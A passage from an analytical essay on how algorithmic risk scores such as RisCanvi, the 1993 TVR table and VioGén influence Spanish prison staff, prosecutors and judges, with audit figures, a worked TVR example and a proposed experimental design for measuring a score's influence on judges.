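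An educator described the same worry about recommending leave. A high risk level "slows you down a bit", he said, because if the leave went wrong people would ask why the team had ignored it. Several staff said the level can be decisive for sexual offences. Like the American judges who fear press coverage, they are thinking about how a decision would look afterwards. Outside such cases, staff seem to treat the level as one consideration among several. Prisoners' lawyers agreed that prison teams usually propose leave when they think the time is right, whatever the level.

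An unchanged level can therefore mean that staff agree with it, or that they disagree but have not bothered or dared to change it. An official count of matches includes both cases. The interviews reveal the difference, but they covered ten people at two prisons, too few to show how common such disagreement is.

### How the number looks in court

The team's report to the supervision judge nearly always gives the risk levels but hardly ever explains them. One prison lawyer said that they sometimes appear only as a row of initials, such as M-M-A-B-A for medium, medium, high, low, high. A psychologist said that the staff do not know how the formula weights the items, so they cannot justify or challenge a result. The judge may therefore receive several pages in favour of leave that also include an unexplained "high".

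Prosecutors know that the prison team could have changed a prisoner's RisCanvi level. The two Barcelona prosecutors whom Alemán Aróstegui interviewed consider RisCanvi more reliable than professional judgment. They said that a high level is impossible to ignore and is usually a reason for them to oppose leave. When the team's report conflicts with the level, they sometimes ask the team to change the level, and they do not consider a written explanation enough. They suspect that teams leave the level unchanged to protect themselves, so that somebody else has to take responsibility for the release.

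Prosecutors can reasonably infer that a team agrees with a level it left unchanged if staff follow the official rules, under which a team that disagrees with a level changes it. The inference is poor if staff behave as they told Alemán Aróstegui they do, because an unchanged level is then no evidence of what the team thinks. In that case, the formula can matter without either group deferring blindly to it, since staff ignore it and prosecutors mistake the unchanged level for the team's agreement.

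The three judges she interviewed all said the risk level is useful but not decisive, and that a high one does not rule out leave if the report explains how staff will manage the risk. Nobody had briefed them on the tool, and only one knew that staff could change a level. That judge found it baffling that a team would recommend leave without lowering a high level, and took this as a sign that the level should count. Another said that judges work "a bit blind" in such cases, and that a high level stands out to the reader. The supervision judge looks for signs that the team believes in its proposal, and refuses leave if the team seems to propose it only because the prisoner's treatment plan had set a date for it.

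The defence lawyers said that prosecutors cite RisCanvi only when it supports their case. They also said that supervision judges, influenced by the prosecutors, give it more weight than the prison staff do. One lawyer had asked several times how the staff had reached a risk level, but each request was refused on the ground that the report already contained the information. The lawyers said that most prisoners do not know RisCanvi exists.

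Martínez Garay's team, which read provincial court rulings on RisCanvi and spoke to lawyers, similarly concluded that prosecutors tend to give very great weight to medium and high risk levels without considering how limited those estimates are. Both studies relied partly on defence lawyers, who are not neutral about prosecutors, but the Barcelona prosecutors themselves said much the same about high levels.

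It is less clear whether judges follow the prosecutors. A prisoner with a high level usually has a bad record too, and a prosecutor might have opposed leave on that record alone. Alemán Aróstegui quotes two other Spanish writers, Rueda Soriano and Navarro Blasco, who say that prosecutors and judges often consider only the result of such tools. This contradicts what the three judges she interviewed said about themselves. Judges who agree to an interview about their reasoning may be more careful than average, or may believe they are.

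The prison regulations forbid the prison administration from basing a decision about a prisoner's behaviour exclusively on automated processing. Alemán Aróstegui notes that no Spanish legal provision expressly prohibits a judge from refusing leave because of the risk score alone. Her interviewees still thought this would be bad reasoning, and one judge said it could leave the prisoner without a proper defence.

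### What a high level is worth

The weight a high risk level deserves depends partly on how often it is right. Dribia Data Research's auditors had records of 220,672 assessments from 2010 to 2021. For breach of sentence, they checked whether a breach followed within six months. For reoffending, they used a much smaller file on people released in 2015, whom researchers had tracked until 2020. They counted only a high level as a prediction that the event would happen. The last column below is calculated from the other three.

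| Risk (full version) | How often it happened | Cases missed (it happened, but the level was low or medium) | False alarms (it did not happen, but the level was high) | High levels that proved right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of sentence | 0.6% | 56% | 24% | about 1% |
| Violent reoffending | 6.8% | 72% | 10% | about 17% |
| Any reoffending | about 29% | 81% | 6% | about 55% |

In 10,000 assessments there would be 58 breaches. The full version would have given a high level in about 26 of those cases and in about 2,360 cases without a breach. Roughly 99 in 100 high levels are therefore false alarms for the risk most directly connected with leave.

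That makes the tool look worse than it is. Many of the people assessed never left the prison during those six months, so they could not have failed to return. People with a high risk level were probably less likely to get leave, which hides some cases where the tool would have been right. The same gap in the records prevents researchers from counting American bail judges' mistakes. The percentages in the first column also cover both versions of the tool, and people who get the full version are probably riskier than average. Even so, an AUC of 0.64 for breach of sentence means the full version ranks people only moderately better than chance.

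The short version did worse, with an AUC of 0.57. None of the breaches in the data followed a high risk level on this version. The auditors also found that the prison computer system used a cut-off of 0.97 for this risk, while the documented cut-off was 3.20.

Prosecutors who also treat a medium level as a warning will see far more false alarms. A 2014 official report on recidivism, summarised by AlgorithmWatch, counted medium and high levels together and found a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 57%. The sensitivity means that 77 of every 100 people who reoffended had been rated medium or high. AlgorithmWatch misreads it as the share of people with those ratings who reoffended. A later analysis of the same data found that more than four in five people with those ratings did not reoffend. If a specialist outlet can misread the figure, a busy court could too. The figures predate the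 latest changes to the tool.

The audit found no serious bias by sex, age or nationality in the full version, but the short version made more mistakes in predicting whether foreigners would reoffend. The Valencia team also found no harsher treatment of foreigners, but thought the tool was too harsh on people with mental illness, addictions or very little money.

### The table of 1993

Prisons under the central government use an older tool, the TVR (table of risk variables). The justice ministry commissioned it in 1993, the year after a prisoner absconded while on leave and took part in the murder of three girls from Alcàsser, near Valencia. Miguel Clemente, a psychologist then at the Complutense University of Madrid, led the research.

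The ten factors have long been public, but the weights were not until Fanega and colleagues found them in an undated, unindexed report on the shelves of a few university libraries. Each factor has a base weight and between two and four levels, starting at zero. The points for a factor are

points = base weight × (level + 1)

so that even the best possible answer adds something. The program then calculates

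x = −3.238 + sum of the points

score = 1,000 × e^x / (1 + e^x)

and a conversion table turns the score into a percentage and a label.

A hypothetical Spanish prisoner has one earlier conviction and has not yet had any leave. He has no drug problem, has never escaped, and plans to stay with his family an hour from the prison.

| Factor | Base weight | Highest level | His level | His points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
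| Foreign nationality | 1.5435 | 3 | 0 | 1.5435 |
| Escapes and breaches | 1.1522 | 3 | 0 | 1.1522 |
| No leave in the past two years | 0.3979 | 1 | 1 | 0.7958 |
| Threats or pressure from others | 0.3656 | 1 | 0 | 0.3656 |
| Conflict or lack of support at home | 0.3523 | 1 | 0 | 0.3523 |
| Drug dependence | 0.3338 | 2 | 0 | 0.3338 |
| Leave address over 400 km away | 0.3271 | 1 | 0 | 0.3271 |
| Strict regime or grave misconduct | 0.3071 | 1 | 0 | 0.3071 |
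| Criminal career | 0.2507 | 1 | 0 | 0.2507 |
| Earlier convictions | 0.2364 | 1 | 1 | 0.4728 |
| **Total** | | | | **5.9009** |

Subtracting 3.238 gives an x of 2.6629, which yields a score of about 934.8. In the conversion table, that score corresponds to 30%, or "normal" risk. If he had also used drugs occasionally, without a lasting recovery, his score would rise to 952.4, which converts to 50%, or "high" risk.

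The percentage is not the prisoner's probability of absconding. A logistic score of 934.8 out of 1,000 would normally mean a 93% chance, but the conversion table changes it to 30%. Real odds can't be estimated from the original sample either, because the researchers built it so that about a third of the prisoners had absconded, surely a far larger share than among prisoners on leave generally. Clemente has said that his team wanted the scale centred on 50%, and that the prison administration set it at 35% to keep more people in prison.

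Now suppose that the same man is not Spanish, and that nothing else about him changes.

| His position | Score | Percentage | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, or a foreigner settled in Spain for years | 934.8 | 30% | Normal |
| EU citizen with good ties and institutional support | 985.3 | 85% | Very high |
| Other foreigner, with reliable people or groups to look after him on leave | 996.8 | 100% | Maximum |
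| Foreigner with no ties and nobody to look after him | 999.3 | 100% | Maximum |

A foreigner without ties would reach the maximum even with the best possible answers to the other nine questions, so good behaviour can't lower the result.

Fanega and colleagues checked all 6,144 possible ways to fill in the table. Only nine give a low or very low risk, while 99.4% give a high risk or worse. They suspect a bias towards false alarms, but the percentage overstates it, as they partly acknowledge, because real prisoners are not spread evenly across the combinations. Three-quarters of the combinations describe a foreigner who has not settled in Spain, and three-quarters describe someone with an escape or breach on record. The example of the Spanish man is a better guide, and it shows that a small change can move an ordinary case from normal to high risk.

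### Rulings that cite the table

For its 2025 investigation *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases*, Civio searched a public database for provincial court rulings from 2024 that mentioned the TVR. It found 250 rulings from 19 courts, including 102 from Madrid. In 206 rulings, the court based its decision on the TVR result. In 169, it refused leave because the risk ranged from high to maximum.

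Civio also reviewed the 1993 study. The sample of nearly 1,500 prisoners included only 83 from outside the European Union who had no ties to Spain, and 62 women. The formula was right about whether people had absconded in 53% to 70% of cases, depending on the level of risk. The prison administration confirmed that nobody has changed the table since. The only amendments, in the early 1990s, were to an accompanying checklist, whose items include whether the result is 65% or more.

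Prison staff told Civio that the TVR result doesn't decide the board's vote. María Yela, a prison psychologist, said that boards turn down some prisoners with good results and support others with bad ones. Ana Gordaliza, an educator who reports to the board at Valdemoro prison, called the table a "slightly scientific whitewash" for decisions that the board has often already made. When the board thinks a foreign prisoner is ready, she said, the report leaves out the TVR and focuses on the host who will take him in. Judge Hall described using scores in the same way, as a public reason for a ruling he may already have settled on.

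Official instructions require a board to give special reasons if it goes against the TVR, and the result must go into the report that reaches the courts. Following the TVR saves the board some writing, as staying within the sentencing guidelines does for Virginia's judges, who must explain any sentence outside them. The TVR can therefore influence decisions even if nobody believes in it.

Courts can also count the same fact twice when they cite the TVR score. Daniel Amelang, a lawyer, described rulings that refuse leave because the prisoner is a foreigner and then cite his high TVR score as a further reason, although the score is high because he is a foreigner. Drug use on an earlier leave can be counted three times: as drug use, as a breach of the leave conditions and as part of the score. In such rulings the score adds no new information, so any extra weight it carries is unjustified.

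Some courts cite the table without really following it. Civio found rulings in which the court overturned a board's proposal for leave despite a "normal" result, because it considered even that risk unacceptable. A court that refuses leave whether the score is 30% or 100% would probably refuse it without a score too.

The 206 rulings are therefore good evidence that Spanish courts use the TVR to justify refusals, but weaker evidence that it causes them. Civio could find only rulings that mention the table, not those in which judges ignored it, so the figures cannot be used to calculate an agreement rate or the share of all leave cases in which the score mattered. Civio asked the interior ministry for TVR results and the boards' subsequent decisions, but the ministry replied that it could not extract such statistics.

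### When judges and boards disagree

In 37 of the 2024 rulings, the provincial court relied on the TVR to overrule the board. The court gave the score more weight than the prison did, or at least said so, and these are the cases in which a court's use of the score is hardest to explain as simple agreement with the prison. Catalan interviewees also described supervision judges refusing leave that a team had supported despite a high risk level.

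Judges also overrule boards in the prisoner's favour. Borja, a former inmate of Valdemoro, told Civio that he had won most of his leaves on appeal. The board had refused him leave, and its report included a bad TVR result. The provincial court in Madrid granted the leave because he had served the required time, had no misconduct on his record and took part in prison activities. The court relied on the requirements in the law, while the board had also considered his long sentence and criminal record.

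Disagreements of that kind may have more to do with the legal test than with the score. The title of Larrauri's work on leave quotes the complaint "they make up their own laws". Pedrosa cites her suggestion that boards read the vague rules differently, and that this may be one reason why access to leave varies between prisons. He adds that some judges and prosecutors impose requirements that the law does not mention. A prisoner can therefore be refused leave at one stage and granted it at the next even if the assessment of risk has not changed.

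The written reasons for refusing leave do not always show whether the score caused the refusal. Boards choose from a list of 67 standard reasons, which Larrauri obtained. According to Fanega and colleagues, none contains a number or mentions the TVR. Borja, however, remembers seeing the letters TVR and a small figure on his refusals, with no explanation of either.

Amelang said that prisoners usually have to complain to the supervision judge without having read the board's report, and that their lawyers receive it only when they appeal to the provincial court. In October 2021 Spain's Constitutional Court held that the authorities had violated a prisoner's right to effective judicial protection by not letting him consult the team's reports behind a refusal of leave.

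## How to design a study that detects a score's influence

Studies of protection orders and prison leave in Spain mostly had to rely on what officials told researchers and what courts wrote. To detect influence, a researcher also needs evidence that the score changed the judge's view. Agreement between scores and rulings is especially weak evidence of this when judges decide in regular ways. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found that small formulas built from court data could reproduce most decisions by a group of magistrate judges, although some judges treated similar defendants very differently.

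### Asking about the last case

If an interviewer asks how much weight a score usually gets, the judge has to average over hundreds of cases. A question about the judge's most recent case is easier to answer accurately. The judge can say what was in the file, when the score came up and what the prosecutor wanted, and the interviewer can check some of this against the record.

Pruss published the interview guide she used with Pennsylvania's judges. In it, she asks about the judge's career and way of sentencing, and for a case "from this past week", before she turns to the risk tool. Later she asks for one case in which the tool changed the sentence and one in which it had no effect, so that neither answer seems expected. She also asks whether the judge infers a defendant's risk from the words "Additional Information". That question can detect influence on a judge who does not think of glancing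 at a label as using a tool.

A judge's most recent case may be routine, but a judge who gets to choose a case will probably pick a dramatic one. An interviewer can ask for both the most recent case and the most recent one in which the score was surprising. Even a judge who remembers a case perfectly may be wrong about what caused the decision. According to the research review in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people's opinions of an AI adviser do not always match how much they rely on it. In one experiment it cites, radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as AI, but the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance. A judge's low opinion of a tool is therefore weak evidence that the tool has no effect.

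Pruss kept interviewing until she heard nothing new, a point qualitative researchers call saturation. In the two largest counties, answers about using the tool began to repeat by her third interview, but the reasons for ignoring it kept varying. Saturation suggests that a researcher has heard the range of views among people willing to talk.

### Judges thinking aloud

A researcher can get closer to the decision by giving judges a realistic file and asking them to think aloud as they read. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) did this in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* with eight sitting judges in two American states, all from districts that use the PSA. The judges had an average of 16 years on the bench. The researchers built the files from real cases in an Iowa county, using only cases of men charged with non-violent offences, and invented the names, dates and race.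 Each judge spent about an hour on a video call and finished 4.4 files on average.

For each file, the judge read the PSA report and chose an option from A (release without conditions) to F (no release). The researchers then showed a counterfactual explanation, a list of single changes to the defendant's details that would each have changed the tool's recommendation. In the training example, the tool recommended D, a meeting with an officer every two weeks. It would have recommended B, a monthly phone call, if the defendant had recently missed one court date instead of two, and E, which includes electronic monitoring, if he had been 21 or 22. After reading this explanation, the judge chose again.

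The hypothetical changes were meant to help judges see how much a recommendation depended on one fact, and so how far to trust it. Instead, the judges took them as real information about the defendant, and some revised their decisions. When the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges ignored them, because nothing about the actual defendant had changed. The researchers gave the last four judges a longer introduction, and nearly all of them could explain the idea back, but they made the same mistake when they read the case files. Only one judge described a use for the information, saying that a big jump from a small change would raise doubts about the tool's arithmetic. Yacoby and colleagues blame legal training, which teaches lawyers to ask what would have happened if the defendant had acted differently, not if he had been a different person.

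All eight judges had passed a short comprehension test, though half needed a second try at one question, so a questionnaire would have recorded that they understood the explanation. A count of changed decisions would have recorded some influence, when the cause was a misunderstanding. The researchers discovered the misunderstanding only because the judges were talking.

One judge claimed never to look at the PSA's recommendations in court. Another reported accepting scores of 1 and 6 but going through the individual risk factors when the score was 3, 4 or 5. A third said officials wanted to assess how well the PSA worked and had asked judges to follow its recommendations. This judge reported doing so even when the conditions seemed demanding for the defendant.

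One of the researchers had attended the training, where the trainers told judges that they kept full discretion but that nobody could evaluate the tool if judges never followed it. One judge had treated these advisory guidelines almost as an order. The written policy would not have revealed this, and an interviewer who had not been at the training might have reported that the court required judges to comply.

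The study cannot show how much the PSA influenced these judges, because all of them saw its recommendation before their first decision. It tested only the explanation, in about 35 readings (eight judges reading an average of 4.4 files each). If something never happens in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, or about 9% for 35 readings. The actual upper limit is higher, because readings by the same judge are not independent.

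Thinking aloud also changes how people read. The researchers asked judges who kept skipping part of the report why, which would draw their attention to a score they might otherwise have ignored. The judges also read four or five files an hour, a much slower pace than a bail court's. And as Yacoby and colleagues acknowledge, judges may play down the tool while they talk to protect their standing as independent professionals.

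### The stories judges tell

The details people choose when they tell a story in an interview can reveal assumptions that they would not state directly. In *Judging Domestic Violence from the Bench*, Kafka, Moracco and colleagues (2019) analysed the anecdotes of 20 American judges who preside over protection-order hearings. The judges sorted cases into "true domestic violence" and "frivolous cases", and often described the people involved using gender stereotypes. Many doubted that protection orders did much to prevent violence. The researchers argue that these biases could lead judges to refuse orders that women need.

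They studied bias, but their method would also suit a study of risk scores. A judge who has already classed a case as "frivolous" might take a high rating as a sign that the woman exaggerated to the police, but might welcome the same rating in a "true" case. A researcher can therefore note where the rating appears in the account of the case. A rating that appears before the judge has decided what kind of case this is may have influenced that decision, while one that appears at the end is more likely to be a supporting detail.

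A judge recalling a case already knows how it ended, and may overstate how much the rating influenced the decision. Anecdotes are best used as leads to check against the case file. Reviewers should also watch for papers that share interviews. Moracco co-wrote an earlier article based on interviews with 20 judges in North Carolina, according to UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Study reveals need to standardize judicial process*. The two sets of 20 judges may well be the same people, in which case the two papers are one body of evidence.

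### Where the file opens

Researchers can observe hearings before they interview judges, rather than after, as in Esthappan's study. For *How do judges make decisions in domestic violence protective order (DVPO) cases?* (2014), researchers watched hearings in two North Carolina counties, used what they saw to write their questions, and then interviewed 20 judges by phone for 30 to 45 minutes each. The judges said they relied on nonverbal cues from the two parties as well as on evidence and testimony, and that they worried about having too little time and information. Observing hearings first lets an interviewer ask about specific cues, such as a silence or a glance.

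An observer looking for a score's influence would record details that nobody remembers afterwards: whether the file opens at the risk report or the woman's statement, who mentions the rating first (the prosecutor, defence lawyer, clerk or judge), and whether the judge's next question follows from it. The observer also needs to note the hearings in which nobody mentions the rating.

The order of the documents in a case file may matter a good deal. In *First Impressions* (2026), people judged products using customer reviews and an AI summary of them. The summary had more influence when it came before the reviews, and when it came after them it often changed nobody's opinion. Negative summaries had more influence than positive ones. Judges may respond differently, but if order affects them too, a risk score could matter more in one court than in another only because the first court's clerk puts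 it ahead of the police report.

A judge may read a page without giving it weight, and a judge who knows that someone is watching may read everything just for show. An observer who watches only the judge can also miss important steps. Most of the judges interviewed in Valencia have court staff look up the case in VioGén, so an observer there should start in the court office.

### What written rulings leave out

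Written rulings are the easiest evidence to obtain, because nobody has to agree to an interview. They show which reasons a court was willing to defend in public. But judges may cite factors, including a risk rating, that made no difference to the decision. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research by Beebe (2006) on American trademark cases, in which courts claim to apply tests of up to thirteen factors but appear to use only two.

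Comparing rulings with the ratings in the files would help. Suppose the rating supports the ruling in 70 of 100 cases, and judges cite it in 42 of those 70 but in only 3 of the 30 where it contradicts the ruling. This would suggest that they use the rating to justify decisions made on other grounds, but it wouldn't prove it, because judges whom the rating had persuaded would cite it too. Judges may also follow a rating without citing it. A judge who followed a low rating may prefer to cite only the conflicting statements, particularly where the higher court thinks little of VioGén, as in Málaga.

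Published rulings are also an unrepresentative sample of cases. *Animal-Inclusive Protection Order Statutes* searched a legal database for judgments applying the laws in 41 American states and Washington DC that let protection orders cover pets. It found 50 written judgments over 18 years, 18 of them from New York and California. Only 38 of the 50 involved gender-based violence. Many courts simply grant or refuse an order without writing a judgment. A researcher who can get access should sample from the court's own register of applications, including refusals that nobody appealed.

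### Inferring deference from laws and audits

Some writers draw conclusions about judges without studying any judge's decisions. In *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, Martínez Cristóbal (2026) concludes that VioGén and RisCanvi have led Spanish professionals, through automation bias, to put aside their own judgment, and that prison supervision judges defer almost completely to RisCanvi. He describes his method as triangulating laws, technical audits, legal scholarship and theories of bureaucracy, but most of these sources do not concern how judges decide.

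His most striking number is that workers accept an algorithm's recommendation 70% to 90% of the time, even when it is plainly wrong. He cites a blog post from a company, Vorlux AI, about how firms must comply with the EU AI Act. The figure covers workers in general, in public and private jobs, and it measures how often they agree with the algorithm, not how much it influences them.

His other evidence has similar gaps. The finding that officials changed only about 5% of VioGén's ratings is about police officers, not judges. The RisCanvi audit measured how often the tool was wrong, not how often judges followed it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets requirements for human oversight but is not evidence of how judges behave. He cites Alemán Aróstegui for judges' near-total deference, but none of the three judges she interviewed described deferring in that way.

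Martínez Cristóbal has a good hypothesis. He argues that officials follow the tool to avoid the blame and paperwork that come with contradicting it, and some Catalan prison staff have described the same motive. In the abstract he states as fact that human oversight does not work in practice, but in the conclusions he writes only that it risks being ineffective. His documents support the second claim. Learning more would require a study that shows judges a rating and records how they use it.

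### A design for protection orders

To test whether the VioGén rating influences the Spanish judges who rule on protection orders, a team could run a study with 24 judges, 12 prosecutors and eight case files.

The team starts from closed cases and changes every detail that could identify the people in them. Court files can supply plenty of material. For *He Will Not Leave Us Alone*, researchers transcribed 89 applicants' written accounts from American protection-order files and recorded the outcome of each hearing and whether weapons were involved. Three experienced judges, who take no further part in the study, then grade the danger in each Spanish file without seeing the police rating. The team keeps only the files on which all three agree.

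In four of the eight files, the rating doesn't match the facts. Two describe grave violence but have a low rating, and two describe a minor incident but have a high one. The other four have ratings that fit, because judges who saw only wrong ratings would soon learn to ignore them. In the Spanish case in which a husband killed his wife after a judge refused her an order, officers had left his record of violence off the form. A realistic mismatch could therefore be a file with a record of violence in the court papers and a low rating based on a form that omits it. The judges should know that the team has edited the files.

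Each file has three versions. The team randomly assigns versions to judges so that every judge sees a mix and every version of each file is used.

| Version | What the judge reads first | What the judge reads next |
|---|---|---|
| Rating late | The case papers without the police risk report | The risk report, with its indicators and risk level |
| Rating first | The risk report, then the case papers | Nothing more |
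| No level | The case papers without the police risk report | The indicators, without the risk level |

After reading the case papers, the judge rates the danger from 0 to 100 and says whether they would grant an order, on what terms, and how confident they are. If there is more to read, the judge reads it and answers the same questions again.

The version without a level is there because the indicators contain facts of their own, and because people sometimes change an answer simply because someone asks twice. The effect of disclosing the level is then

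influence (late) = average change after seeing the level − average change after seeing only the indicators

counting movement towards the rating as positive. The result could be too small, because a judge who has already committed to a view may be reluctant to change it, and the shoppers' experiment points the same way. So the team also compares judges who start with the rating with judges who have the same facts but never see the level:

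influence (first) = average view when the rating opens the file − average final view without a level

Doctors have already taken part in before-and-after studies of this kind. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an assessment, saw an AI system's advice and made another. The researchers then estimated how much of the final answer came from each source:

final answer = constant + b × own first answer + c × advice

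The experts gave the advice a weight (c) of around 0.5 and their own opinion a slightly higher weight (b). They moved towards the advice whether it was better or worse than their first answer, and moved further under time pressure.

A similar calculation works for a single judge if the team asks at the end what number on the scale a "high" rating stands for. Suppose a judge puts the danger at 30, sees a high rating, moves to 45, and later says that "high" means about 80. The judge has moved 15 of the 50 points between 30 and 80, so the rating has a weight of 0.3.

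Recording judges' confidence before they see the rating would show whether it influences only hesitant judges. An analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) covered 206 answers from 27 people who at first disagreed with an AI system. The more confident they were, the less likely they were to switch, with an odds ratio of 0.58. If that is the effect of one point on the five-point confidence scale, one more point would lower a 50% chance of switching to 37%. Many judges may be hesitant in protection-order cases with two conflicting accounts.

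Each judge also writes a short ruling on each of two files that include a rating, without knowing that the team will compare the rulings with the numbers. The comparison has four possible results.

| | The ruling cites the rating | The ruling does not cite the rating |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's view moved towards the rating | Open influence | Hidden influence |
| The judge's view did not move | Decoration | No sign of influence |

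The 12 prosecutors read the same files in the same three versions and say what they would request, which tests whether the rating could influence judges through these requests. An interviewer then talks to judges and prosecutors separately, so that neither group adjusts its account to the other's. Both groups describe their last real case with a high rating, and the prosecutors also explain when they mention a rating in court and when they leave it out. Separate interviews exposed the misunderstanding between Catalan prosecutors and prison staff over unchanged RisCanvi levels.

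Eight files would take nearly two hours at the pace of the judges in Yacoby and colleagues' study, so each judge needs two sessions. Judges should think aloud only on the last two files, so that talking doesn't affect the first six.

### What would count against influence

Researchers should publish their planned tests before they collect any data. Otherwise they could treat almost any result as a sign of influence, by claiming that judges who change their decisions are deferring to the score and that those who don't are hiding their deference.

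A yes-or-no decision is not a sensitive enough measure for a study of this size. Grgić-Hlača's participants changed 7% of their predictions. If Spanish judges changed 7% of their decisions when they saw the level and 2% when they did not, the team would need about 270 readings of each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference, but it will have 64.

The danger scale is more sensitive than the decision because it can show changes in a judge's view that are too small to change the decision. The four contradictory files give 96 readings, or 32 for each version. If judges' views of the same file typically differ by about 20 points, the study would reliably detect a difference of about 14 points between two versions. If the rating is 40 points away from a judge's own view, a judge who gives it a weight of 0.5, as the pathologists did with their advice, would shift by 20 points,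 which the study would probably detect. A judge who gives it a weight of 0.2 would shift by 8 points, which the study would probably miss. Comparing judges with their own earlier answers should make somewhat smaller shifts detectable.

A statistically insignificant result is therefore weak evidence that a score has no influence. Researchers would do better to set a limit in advance, such as 15 points, and rule out a large influence only if the whole margin of error lies below it. A pilot study could help set the limit by asking judges how much their view of the danger would have to change before they altered the terms of an order.

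The team can state other tests in advance as well. It would count against influence if

- judges moved no further after seeing the level than after seeing only the indicators
- prosecutors requested the same measures with and without the level
- judges could describe their last high-rated case step by step, and the rating came up only after they had settled on a ruling.

The plan also needs a rule for when the interviews and the numbers conflict. If judges deny that the rating matters but their views change, the team should use the numbers to decide whether it had an effect, and the interviews can help explain how. If judges say that it matters but their views don't change, the team should report only that judges believe the rating influences them.

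A rating that has no effect on decisions about edited case files could still affect decisions in real cases, where a mistake has consequences. Observing the same courts for a few days and reading a sample of their rulings would show whether the rating comes up in ways that the experiment did not capture.

### Recruitment, confidentiality and coding

Finding 24 judges would be hard. Pruss approached 86 judges and interviewed 15. At that rate, the team would have to invite about 140. If judges agreed as readily as in the Valencia region, where nine of the 16 took part, 43 invitations would be enough. Pruss also asked judges to suggest colleagues, which helps recruit more judges but tends to bring in similar people.

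Interviewers affect the answers they get. Pruss writes that being a white researcher from a respected local university helped her build rapport with judges, many of whom were white. She also paid two consultants from a community group, one of whom had been in prison, to comment on her interview guide. One of the consultants worried that the tool would make judges overlook the circumstances of the people they sentence, so Pruss added questions about that. A team studying protection orders could ask women who have applied for one to comment on its interview guide.

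Several of Pruss's judges were ashamed to admit on the record that they did not know the tool. An interviewer can make this easier to admit by asking about training first, since judges are not to blame for poor training. The invitation can truthfully say the study is about how judges assess danger from case papers, without singling out the rating. If so, the team must explain the full purpose afterwards and let anyone withdraw.

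Confidentiality is harder to protect in a small group. Where a region has only 16 such judges, a quotation with a town or a length of service could identify the speaker. The team can name only large areas and leave out recognisable cases. Pruss's guide has the interviewer state the judge's name on the recording, but a code number would be safer. If someone outside the team keeps the list of names and numbers, the researchers can still match judges' answers to their rulings.

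Two people should code the interviews separately, without knowing which version of a file the judge saw. Two coders can agree by chance, just as a judge and a score can. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each mark 10% of passages as showing influence, and they agree on 90 passages out of 100. Chance alone would produce agreement on 82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. With a kappa this low, the coders should rewrite their definitions and start again.

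Pruss also looked for evidence against her themes as new interviews came in, and she used member checks, which means asking interviewees whether the researcher has understood them correctly. A member check can catch a misunderstanding, but it also lets a judge soften an awkward admission, so the team should keep the original answer next to the correction.
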